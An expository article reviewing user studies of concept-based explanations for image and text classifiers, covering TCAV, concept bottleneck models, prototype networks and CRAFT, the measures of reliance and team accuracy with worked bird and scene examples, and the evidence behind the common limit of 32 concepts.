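# User studies of concept-based explanations in decision-making

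## Concept-based explanations and how their usefulness is measured

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction, or for some inner part of the model, in terms of attributes that people can recognise, such as "striped chest" and "white throat" for a photograph of a bird. It may take the form of words, scores or example images. An image classifier computes a label from the colour values of thousands of pixels through layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it produces along the way have no names. Explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make such systems understandable to their users, has produced many methods for naming these numbers.

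Much of the interest in concept-based explanations comes from settings in which a model advises and a person decides. A radiologist who can see which signs of arthritis a model found in an X-ray ought to notice when one of them is an artefact, and discount the advice. Researchers run user studies to test whether people actually do this. In these experiments, some participants predict, check or use a model's output with the help of an explanation, while others do the same without one. Such studies are scarce, and Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, still described the evidence for concept-based approaches as very limited.

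### Three explanations of one bird

Take a photograph of a Savannah sparrow, a small brown bird with a striped chest, and a model that has to name its species.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) presented a method that scores named concepts for a trained model without changing the model. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* calls it TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test the concept "striped", an analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the model and records the numbers that one layer produces. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the "striped" direction. For each Savannah sparrow photograph, the analyst then computes how the model's score for "Savannah sparrow" would change if the layer's numbers moved slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the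 share of these photographs for which the change is positive. If it is positive for 45 of 50 photographs, the score is 0.9.

That number describes the species as a whole, so a user learns little from it about a particular photograph. It also counts only the sign of each change, so a concept can score 0.9 even if its influence on every picture is very small. Since even a random set of pictures yields some direction, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5. Another difficulty is that a concept means whatever its example pictures have in common. When the researchers ranked images of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes.

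A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. It first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its final label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote it as two functions, one applied to the output of the other:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here x is the photograph, c is the list of predicted concept values and y is the species. In their bird model, c had 112 entries and y could be any of 200 species. The function f never receives the photograph, so it cannot use any information that g fails to capture in c.

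This structure allows an intervention, in which the user changes a predicted concept value and the model recomputes its label. Bogani and colleagues illustrate it with a bird whose striped chest the model fails to detect. With invented weights, suppose f adds 2 points for "striped chest", subtracts 1 point for "warm-coloured eyebrow", and outputs "Savannah sparrow" when the total is above zero and "Le Conte's sparrow" otherwise. If g detects the eyebrow but misses the stripes, the total is −1 and the label is wrong. When the user sees the stripes and switches that value from 0 to 1, the total becomes +1 and the label changes to "Savannah sparrow". The intervention changes c but not g or f, so the model may well miss the stripes on the next bird too. Koh and colleagues reported from simulated corrections that interventions raise accuracy. They stress that an intervention changes the model's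 value for a concept without changing the concept in the world.

The bottleneck slightly reduced accuracy on birds (the best version had an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for a standard network). The training data matters more for anyone who shows these concepts to people, because it gave every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. A Savannah sparrow photographed from behind would therefore be labelled as having a striped chest, even though a participant checking the concept against the picture could not see its chest.

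Prototype explanations match parts of the input to parts of training images that the model treats as typical of a class, without using words. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet, which learns ten prototypes per species and ties each to a patch of a training photograph. Given the sparrow, the network measures how far each patch of the image lies from each prototype, converts short distances into high similarity scores, and keeps the highest score for each prototype. Each species' total is a weighted sum of these scores. The user sees the bird's chest beside a chest from the training set, along with the similarity score.

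In the published example, the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow. Its head scored 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against one for Brewer's sparrow. With the initial training weights (1 for a species' own prototypes, −0.5 for those of other species), these two comparisons alone would add about 3.2 points to the clay-coloured sparrow's total and subtract about 0.5 from the Brewer's sparrow's. The main attraction of the design is that the comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the label. But the explanation does not show the user whether two patches match because of their stripes, their colour or the lighting.

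### Opinions, predictions and caught errors

Participants' opinions are the easiest data to collect. Preference ratings record which explanation they like better, and trust ratings record how far they agree with statements such as "I trust this AI". These ratings can show whether people would be willing to use a system, but they are weak evidence of what people do with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. The two are loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the system's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Even a stronger correlation would not show whether they followed the right recommendations.

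In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that participants preferred one type of explanation but performed better with another when the AI was wrong. Participants looked at photographs of plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, with advice from a simulated AI. One explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, much as a concept explanation would. The other showed four similar plates, which is closer to a prototype explanation. Most participants (63%) preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. When the advice was wrong, however, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredient list.

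Forward simulation is a test in which a person predicts what the model will output for a given input. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, specify that the true answer doesn't affect the score. Someone who correctly predicts that the model will call our Savannah sparrow a Le Conte's sparrow has succeeded. Good scores are evidence that people have learned something about how the model behaves. But a birdwatcher who knows nothing about the model can score 80% against a model that is right 80% of the time by naming each bird correctly, so the informative cases are those the model gets wrong.

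Simulation tests also require people to study the explanation, which they can ignore in an ordinary decision. Buçinca and colleagues ran their food task as both a simulation test and a decision task. In the simulation test, participants were 64% accurate with either explanation, and a majority preferred the similar plates. In the decision task, the preference reversed and the 15-point gap on wrong advice appeared. This is only one task with one pair of explanations, but it shows that simulation scores can't be relied on to predict decision quality.

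Error detection is closer to what an overseer needs. Participants judge whether a particular prediction is wrong, or whether the model has a general fault, such as dependence on a spurious feature (one that correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, like a hospital's tag on an X-ray). A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a person who flags every prediction catches every error. Participants who detect an error may also be unable to correct it. For example, they may be sure that a bird is not a Le Conte's sparrow without knowing which of the other 199 species it is.

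### Agreement, reliance and team accuracy

The remaining measures use the person's final decisions. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the model's label. Over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong answers that the person follows, and under-reliance is the share of its correct answers that the person rejects. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when the person has the model's help.

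Suppose a person classifies 100 birds, each from one of two species, using a model that labels 80 of them correctly. The person follows the model on 76 of the 80 correct labels and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two species, rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer, so the person is correct on 76 + 8 = 84 birds. A second person sees the same labels with a more persuasive explanation, and follows the model on 78 of the 80 correct labels and 18 of the 20 wrong ones.

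| Measure | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | (76 + 12) / 100 = 88% | (78 + 18) / 100 = 96% |
| Over-reliance | 12 / 20 = 60% | 18 / 20 = 90% |
| Under-reliance | 4 / 80 = 5% | 2 / 80 = 2.5% |
| Team accuracy | (76 + 8) / 100 = 84% | (78 + 2) / 100 = 80% |

Agreement has risen by eight points and accuracy has fallen by four. The second person now does exactly as well as the model would alone. The general formulas show why. Write p for the model's accuracy, o for over-reliance and u for under-reliance. In a two-class task:

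agreement rate = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o

team accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

Extra agreement raises both quantities when the model is right, but raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount when the model is wrong. With more than two classes, someone who rejects a wrong label may choose another wrong one, so the last term must be multiplied by the share of such rejections that end in the correct label.

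An agreement rate alone therefore cannot show whether an explanation helped. Team accuracy can, but it may hide two opposite changes that cancel out. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which used highlighted words and written arguments as explanations. Accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, with almost no net change. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar trade-off. People who saw examples were readier to switch to correct advice than people who saw feature-based explanations, but they were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Both effects have wide margins of error.

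A combined score for "appropriate reliance", which credits people for following right advice and overriding wrong advice, can rise even when people don't get better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in plain language raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet the rate at which participants overrode wrong advice, which overseers would want to increase, was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

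Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a more basic objection to the usual definitions. They argue that if a person would have given the same answer anyway, one cannot say that the person relied on the model. Reliance is visible only where the person and the model disagree, so researchers need the person's own first answer. For example, before seeing any labels, the first person in the table might have correctly named 60 of the 80 birds the model got right and 13 of the 20 it got wrong. Then 7 of the 12 wrong labels this person ended up with would be mistakes they had already made. The person would have switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one in 5 of 13 cases, or 38%, which is much less alarming than the 60% in the table.

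The same first answers let Guo and colleagues separate two sources of loss. People can switch to the model's answer too often or too rarely, or they can switch on the wrong birds. This person disagreed with the model on 33 birds and switched on 21 of them, rightly on 16 and wrongly on 5. If those 21 switches had covered all 20 disagreements in which the model was right and only one of the other 13, team accuracy would have been 92% rather than 84%. The photographs may not contain enough evidence to choose that well, so Guo and colleagues use an ideal decision-maker with the same information as their benchmark. Telling people how accurate the model is might fix the first problem but would do much less for the second.

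Collecting participants' first answers changes the behaviour being studied, in the direction that designers of explanations hope for. Buçinca and colleagues point to earlier work in which people who had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice made better final decisions than people who did not.

### What the comparison groups are for

All of these measures need comparison groups. An unaided group does the task without the model, which shows whether the model helps. A label-only group sees the predicted label but no explanation, which shows what the explanation adds. In the food experiment, participants were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with only a recommendation, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. Without the label-only group, the explanation would appear to add 28 points, when 22 of them came with the recommendation. The two smaller groups had only 18 and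 19 members, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain.

A study that leaves out the unaided group can't show whether people would do better without help. If people scored 80% with labels and 83% with explanations, the explanations would seem to help, even if the same people would score 85% on their own.

The comparison should also include the model's accuracy on its own. The simulated food adviser was right 75% of the time, slightly more than the people it advised with explanations. Bansal and colleagues found across earlier studies that the model alone was more accurate than people using it. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, people with the model 74.6% and the model alone 87.0%. Bansal and colleagues use the term complementary performance for a team that beats both the person and the model. To give teams a fair chance of achieving it, they chose cases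 on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On beer reviews, unaided participants scored 82% and the AI 84%. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and stated confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Both teams beat the person and the AI alone, but the explanation added no measurable benefit. Showing the recommendation with its confidence is a stricter baseline than showing the recommendation alone, and some explanations that improve on the weaker baseline might not improve on the stricter one.

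In studies of concept bottleneck models, it is useful to add a group that can edit the concepts. Bogani and colleagues compared unaided participants with those who saw only the label, those who could see the concepts, and those who could also edit them. Comparing the last two groups separates the value of reading a concept from the value of changing it.

### Lay people on simple tasks, experts on real ones

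Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, a system's intended users do all or part of the real task, as when doctors make diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the application and that lay people can do, such as asking online workers to tell two sparrows apart. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and includes tests such as a simulated correction of concepts. The first two categories are not always easy to separate. Buçinca and colleagues count their food task as close to application-grounded because they regard ordinary eaters as the intended users of nutrition advice.

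Most studies use simplified tests because lay participants are cheap and plentiful, which allows hundreds of them and several comparison groups, and because the researcher can fix how often the model errs. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Tests with experts give more direct evidence of how well an explanation does its intended job, but experts are expensive and few, so the samples tend to be small.

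It is hard to predict whether a study of lay people will overestimate or underestimate how much an explanation helps experts. An ornithologist can check "striped chest" against the photograph far more reliably than an online worker can, and so is more likely to catch the model's mistake. But the ornithologist also needs less help, and so has less accuracy to gain.

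## Can people predict a model after seeing its concepts?

Forward simulation suits online workers because the test requires no knowledge of subjects such as birds or X-rays. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) built such a test for image classifiers. Each participant, called a meta-predictor, learns from examples to predict the model's outputs on new inputs. The researchers used the test to compare attribution maps, which are heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced the label. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) then ran the same test on concept explanations.

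### Learning with explanations, predicting without them

Participants begin with a practice session and a quiz on the instructions, then complete three rounds. In each round, they study five images, each shown with the model's label and, in most groups, an explanation. They then predict the model's label for seven new images shown without labels or explanations. The five studied examples remain available during the test, so the predictions depend little on memory. Participants never see the true labels. Each test also includes one of the images just studied, and the researchers exclude anyone who gets that one wrong.

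The new images come without explanations because an explanation can reveal the model's prediction. Colin and colleagues imagine an attribution method that encodes only that prediction. It might colour the left half of the picture for "wolf" and the right half for "husky". Participants who could see the colouring during the test would soon predict every output correctly without learning how the model tells the animals apart. The colouring would not help them predict from the picture alone.

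Concept explanations can leak the model's output in the same way. In the earlier sparrow example, a participant who saw the points for each concept could add them up and name the label without seeing the photograph. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a forward simulation test with this weakness. Participants classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news texts unaided, then predicted the model's output after seeing how much each concept had contributed to it. The researchers also picked texts on which the models were 80% to 90% accurate, so participants could score well just by classifying the texts correctly.

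To measure what an explanation adds, Colin and colleagues divide one group's accuracy by another's:

Utility-K = accuracy after K examples with explanations / accuracy after the same K examples without explanations

For example, one group learned about a husky classifier with maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method. After five examples, this group correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's outputs, compared with 55.7% for the group without explanations. Utility-5 is the ratio of these accuracies, 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39, and a score of 1 would mean that the explanations didn't help. The accuracies were 85.7% and 66.2% after ten examples, a ratio of 1.29, and 84.1% and 62.9% after fifteen, a ratio of 1.34. The published overall score is also 1.34, which matches the ratio of the two groups' average accuracies.

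Because the score is a ratio, its maximum depends on how well people do without explanations. They averaged 61.6% on the husky task, so a perfect explanation would score 1.62. On a leaf task they averaged 75.2%, which lowered the maximum to 1.33. Utility scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare, and it helps to look at the accuracies as well.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

In the husky task, participants have to find a bias. The model separates huskies from wolves by a spurious feature, the background (snow or grass). It mislabels half of the images that participants see, so anyone who just names the animal would score 50%. In the leaf task, the model sorts leaves into the birch family and the staff-vine family. The two families can't be told apart by the leaves' outlines, so participants have to notice the veins or the edges. In the fox task, an ordinary image classifier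 confuses red foxes with kit foxes, a different species. It is also wrong on half of the images, and participants have to work out when it will fail.

1,150 people took part online, and the analyses cover the 723 who passed the checks, about 30 per group on each task. Every participant saw one task and one kind of explanation. Besides the group without explanations, a control group saw maps of what tends to catch the eye in a picture, computed without the model. This group was there to check whether any colourful overlay helps by making people pay more attention. The control group scored slightly below the group without explanations on huskies and foxes and slightly above it on leaves, so attention alone is unlikely to account for the gains.

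Three of the six attribution methods were reliably better than no explanation on the husky task, and three were on the leaf task, but only SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many slightly altered copies of an image, was among them both times. The plain saliency map tied for last on huskies (1.06) and was among the best on leaves (1.13). Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps suit fine details such as leaf veins but obscure large features such as snow, while Grad-CAM's blurred maps suit large features and obscure fine details. If they are right, a user would need some idea of what the model relies on to choose the method that best shows it.

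None of the six methods helped on foxes. Colin and colleagues examined the maps to find out why, and the reason seemed to be that the highlighted regions looked too alike in the two classes. A map may show that the model used the ears, but if foxes in both classes have similar ears, the user still doesn't know which property of the ears counted. On a scale where higher means more alike, the regions scored between 0.378 and 0.41 on foxes and between 0.241 and 0.309 on huskies. The complexity of the maps did not explain the failure on foxes. The usual computed measures of faithfulness, which estimate how well a map reflects what drives the model's output, did not predict which maps helped people. If anything, the more faithful maps were slightly less useful.

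This fits the idea that people had only the "where" and were missing the "what". The leaf results fit it less well, because maps from the Integrated Gradients method reliably helped people predict the model even though the regions they highlighted scored 0.411, higher than any method's regions scored on foxes.

### From "where" to "what"

CRAFT tries to identify the concepts behind a model's prediction, which attribution maps don't show. For example, a standard classifier labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An attribution map highlights parts of the photograph without explaining why they matter. CRAFT connects the label to two concepts: dirt, which is common in pictures of the "shovel" class, and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow.

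The method starts with the images to which the model gives a particular label, whether rightly or wrongly, and cuts them into crops. It runs the crops through the model up to a chosen layer and stores the layer's numbers in a matrix A, with one row per crop. It then searches for two smaller matrices, neither with negative entries, whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a direction in the layer and serves as one concept. The entries of U give the strength of each concept in each crop. Fel and colleagues extract 25 concepts, within the range of 8 to 32 examined in other experiments on output prediction. To rank them, they randomly turn down the concepts' strengths and measure how much the model's output varies. The concepts have no names, so a user sees the crops in which a concept is strongest and has to recognise that they all show, say, a saw blade. CRAFT also maps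 where each concept appears in an individual picture.

Fel and colleagues tested three kinds of concept explanation on the husky, leaf and fox tasks. One group saw the full CRAFT explanation, another saw the concepts without the maps, and a third saw concepts from ACE, an earlier method that cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. The table gives each group's accuracy, averaged over the three rounds, with its Utility score in brackets.

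| Explanation during learning | Huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (1.00) | 75.2% (1.00) | 59.9% (1.00) |
| Best attribution map for the task | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE concepts | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT concepts without maps | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT concepts with maps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

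The husky result is impressive because people who had studied at most 15 examples predicted nearly every output of a model that was wrong half the time. But concepts alone scored only 2.3 points above the best attribution map, a gap that chance could easily produce with groups of 22 and about 30 people. The combination of concepts and maps did stand out. On leaves, full CRAFT clearly beat no explanation, but it led the best attribution map by only about one point, which chance could also produce. Fel and colleagues report a significant improvement on two of the three tasks, but the evidence that CRAFT beats no explanation is much stronger than the evidence that it beats the best maps.

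Participants were also not randomly assigned to see concepts or maps, because Fel and colleagues recruited new people for the three concept groups and took the other figures from the earlier experiment. The new participants needed 5,000 completed tasks on the platform to qualify, while most of the earlier ones had needed 10,000 or a special certificate. This lower requirement, if it had any effect, probably lowered CRAFT's scores. The concept groups were small (22 to 32 people), and the husky groups add up to 76 although the paper gives a total of 84. These problems are unlikely to account for the 12-point lead on huskies, but they are a reason not to read much into the small gaps.

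If attribution maps failed because they show where a model looks but not what it sees there, concepts should have helped most on the fox task. Instead, all three concept groups did worse than people who saw no explanations. The ACE group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so its concepts may have misled people. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) suggests that attribution maps may also fail in complex cases because the models themselves need to be brought closer to human reasoning. The fox result seems to fit this second reason better. If the classifier's errors follow no rule that a person could grasp, people can't learn one from 15 examples, however good the explanations are.

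The trouble on foxes may also have arisen because the concepts were hard to recognize. Fel and colleagues tested how recognizable concepts were in a separate experiment with other images. They showed 73 volunteers sets of five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, and asked them to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People who worked in machine learning succeeded 70% of the time and lay people 61%. When CRAFT used an earlier layer of the model to split a concept into narrower ones, these figures rose to 75% and 67%, though only the lay people's improvement was statistically significant. Most people could therefore see what a concept's crops had in common, but lay participants still often missed the odd one.

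### Leaving the explanation on the screen

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, dealt with leakage in another way. In their study of March 2026, participants saw the explanation during the test and only the AI's decision was hidden from view. They preregistered the study, which means that they fixed the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting any data. (They describe the participants in the husky, leaf and fox tasks as having predicted from explanations too, but those participants saw none at the test.)

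The explanations were heatmaps in the style of attribution maps and involved no concepts. Each of the 200 participants looked at curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Every curve was a random wiggle with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added at a random place. The heatmap marked the part of the curve that determined the class. Because peaks and valleys could occur anywhere, participants could not infer the class from the position of the marked part and had to look at the curve underneath. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's decision after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

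Baer and colleagues varied how correct the heatmap was. One group saw a heatmap that covered the decisive stretch exactly. The other groups saw one shifted sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
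| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Baer and colleagues found that more correct explanations improved prediction, though they did not detect a gain at every step. Prediction accuracy was 14.6 points higher with a fully correct heatmap than with a 70% correct one. Between 100% and 85%, the difference was 6.6 points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 15, so it is unclear whether small errors matter. Between 70% and 55%, there was no detectable difference, and they could rule out one as large as 10 points. They had no group without heatmaps, so they could not test whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

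Participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the decisions, while many others scored close to chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the model.

These results also help explain why more faithful attribution maps were no more useful on huskies and leaves. Those maps came from different methods, so they differed in appearance as well as faithfulness, and either difference could have affected participants. Here only the heatmap's position changed, and a large enough error made participants' predictions worse. It is unknown whether errors in concept explanations have the same effect. A concept explanation can be wrong about which concepts are present or how much each one counts, and Baer and colleagues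 note that studying these errors would require a separate manipulation.

### What a correct prediction leaves out

People who can predict a model well on new inputs have learned something useful about how it behaves, which they could not do merely by liking the explanation. In the heatmap study, 40% of the people in the 70% overlap group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group predicted it barely better than by guessing.

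It is less certain what people learned. Of the 23 participants who predicted at least 80% of the decisions with a fully correct heatmap, only 12 could name the peaks and valleys that the AI used. Nine described some other pattern and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI's rule, or known the rule but struggled to put it into words. An abstract curve is hard to describe, so the written answers probably understate what people knew.

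Counterfactual simulation would distinguish some of these cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it as predicting what the model will do with a changed input, after seeing the original input, the output and the explanation. Suppose a participant has learned to predict that the model will answer "wolf" for snowy pictures. The model might be responding to the snow or to the pale colours that come with it. Both guesses lead to the same predictions for ordinary photographs, so telling them apart requires a changed picture, such as one with pale sand in place of the snow.

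The husky and fox tasks limited the effect of prior knowledge by including many of the model's mistakes. Prior knowledge becomes a problem again when researchers replace the participants with a language model to save money. In *ConSim* (2025), the language model receives short texts, such as biographies, along with a classifier's outputs and the concepts that counted for or against them, and then predicts the outputs for new texts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can predict the outputs without using the explanations. Their scores are therefore a doubtful substitute for an experiment with people.

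People who can predict a model accurately may still be poor at overseeing it. Someone who has learned that snow leads the model to answer "wolf" can notice that it has mislabelled a husky in the snow only if they recognise the husky. On the leaf task, lay people could learn to predict the model about 86% of the time and still be unable to tell whether it had the plant family right. The participants in these experiments never had to name the animal or plant, or decide whether to accept the model's label, so their scores don't show how many of its mistakes they would have caught.

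## How many concepts people can use: 8, 16 or 32

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) describes CRAFT's 25 concepts as an arbitrary number. The bird bottleneck model uses 112, and some methods use more than a thousand. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether people can reason with so many concepts, and concluded that explanations become much less useful beyond 32. The evidence for that limit is a single experiment with 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform.

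### Adding up a concept score

The model in the experiment sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or street. For each scene, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the objects in the photograph. It adds up weights as in the sparrow example, plus a constant:

score = constant + sum of the weights of the concepts present

The example for "bedroom" has 37 concepts, including bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5), sofa (−1.3), chair (−0.8) and windowpane (+0.8). A hotel room with a bed, a window, a chair and a sofa would score 4.2 + 0.8 − 0.8 − 1.3 = 2.9, leaving aside the constant, which the published example omits. A person who overlooks the sofa would get 4.2, and one who overlooks the bed would get −1.3. Unlike the weights in a concept bottleneck model, these weights only describe correlations between the objects and the model's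 output. That may be why the list also contains sky, at +1.3.

The formula predicts the scene with the highest score, so missing a concept matters only if it changes which scene that is. This can happen on the study's practice page, where the photograph contains a wall, a floor and a person. The table shows the scores for four unnamed scenes when a participant has ticked the wall and the person.

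| | Floor missed | Floor ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | 4.81 | 6.44 |
| Scene 2 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Scene 3 | 6.46 | 4.22 |
| Scene 4 | −0.43 | −2.09 |

Ticking "floor" adds 1.63 to the score for Scene 1 and subtracts 2.24 from the score for Scene 3. Someone who misses the floor and doesn't tick it will therefore predict Scene 3, when the correct ticks would give Scene 1.

### Ticking 8, 16 or 32 boxes

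Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph while the scores of four candidate scenes updated on screen. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. One group of 25 people worked with 8 concepts and another 25 with 16, and each person saw ten photographs. With 32 concepts, the task was too long and overwhelming with ten photographs, so 50 people saw five each. A fourth group of 25 saw no concepts. For each candidate scene, they saw ten example photographs that the model had assigned to it, and they predicted the model's choice for ten new photographs.

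This is a forward simulation test with the explanation left on the screen. The scores didn't reveal the model's output, because they came from the participant's own ticks. But participants didn't need to learn anything about the model, because the researchers used only photographs on which the formula, given the correct concepts, agreed with the model. Anyone who ticked every box correctly would have scored 100%.

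| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The second column gives recall, the share of the concepts present that participants ticked. Recall doesn't count false alarms, where participants ticked an absent object, although these can also make the wrong scene rank first.

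The last column mixes two measures. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the scene that scored highest based on the participant's ticks, even if the participant chose a different scene. The examples group had no scores, so its figure must come from participants' choices. If someone in a concept group distrusted the scores and judged by eye, their choice would not have affected the result.

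All four groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over examples. The 8-concept group's 4.8-point lead is small, but individual scores varied so much that its margin of error is roughly 15 points either way. The experiment was too small to show whether concepts or examples work better, but it does show that the examples took less time.

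### Where the limit of 32 comes from

Prediction accuracy was practically the same with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, so it doesn't support a limit, although the groups were too small to rule out a real difference of about ten points. No one tried the task with more than 32 concepts. The only evidence for a limit is therefore recall, time and participants' stated preferences.

Recall fell by about 15 points between 8 and 32 concepts, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the drop came between 8 and 16 concepts, and the further fall of about four points between 16 and 32 could easily be due to chance. Based on recall alone, the limit on how many concepts people can use would be closer to 8 than to 32.

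The longer lists also contained different concepts. One 32-concept list included an ashcan, a pedestal and a trade name, which are probably harder to spot than a wall or the sky, so part of the fall in recall may be due to the concepts rather than the length of the list. Some of these concepts also had tiny weights, such as −0.01 for the trade name in one scene's formula. Missing them would rarely change which scene came first, which may be why predictions held steady while recall fell.

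Participants took longer per photograph when there were more concepts because they had to judge every one. But they spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. A user of a concept bottleneck model may check only two or three concepts, so the extra time matters mainly for people who have to verify the whole list.

Participants saw how often formulas with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's predictions, then chose the size they preferred. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for 4. Although 94% preferred 32 or fewer, 73% preferred 16 or fewer, so the same answers could support a limit of 16. No participant had worked with a list of 64 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model might accept longer lists than these participants.

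The amount of detail in an explanation can affect how people perform without detectably changing how they rate it. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment on explanations made of logical symbols, which differed in how they simplified irrelevant details. These differences affected how accurately people answered (though the effect was only just statistically significant) and how long they took, but had no detectable effect on their confidence or on how useful they found the explanations.

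The choice of photographs probably made long lists look worse than they are. Participants learned that formulas with more concepts match the model more often. The advantage of longer formulas would show up on photographs where a short formula gives the wrong scene even when participants tick the right concepts, but the study left those photographs out. On an ordinary mix of photographs, participants might have made better predictions with 32 concepts than with 8.

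That advantage depends on the method, though. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* tested methods that discover their own concepts, using increasing numbers of concepts. With two methods, the explanations matched the model better as concepts were added, until the gains levelled off. With four others, including CRAFT, they improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. For such methods, a short list may match the model almost as well as a long one.

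A short list can still contain the wrong concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted their formulas for the same model on two collections of labelled photographs. With the first collection, the top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the second, they were plaything and road.

### How the limit became a design rule

Later papers state the limit more firmly than the experiment supports. *UFO* (2023), whose method lets users set the number of concepts, uses 16 in its main experiments because people can "realistically only reason with" a small number, typically 16 or 32. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites 32 as a strict upper bound. It also presents as an advantage of its method that most of its explanations have at most 8 concepts, which it describes as the best range for human accuracy.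 In the experiment, the 8-concept group led the 32-concept group by 1.2 points. *CoProNN* (2024) more mildly advises using a relatively small set of intuitive concepts to avoid overwhelming the user.

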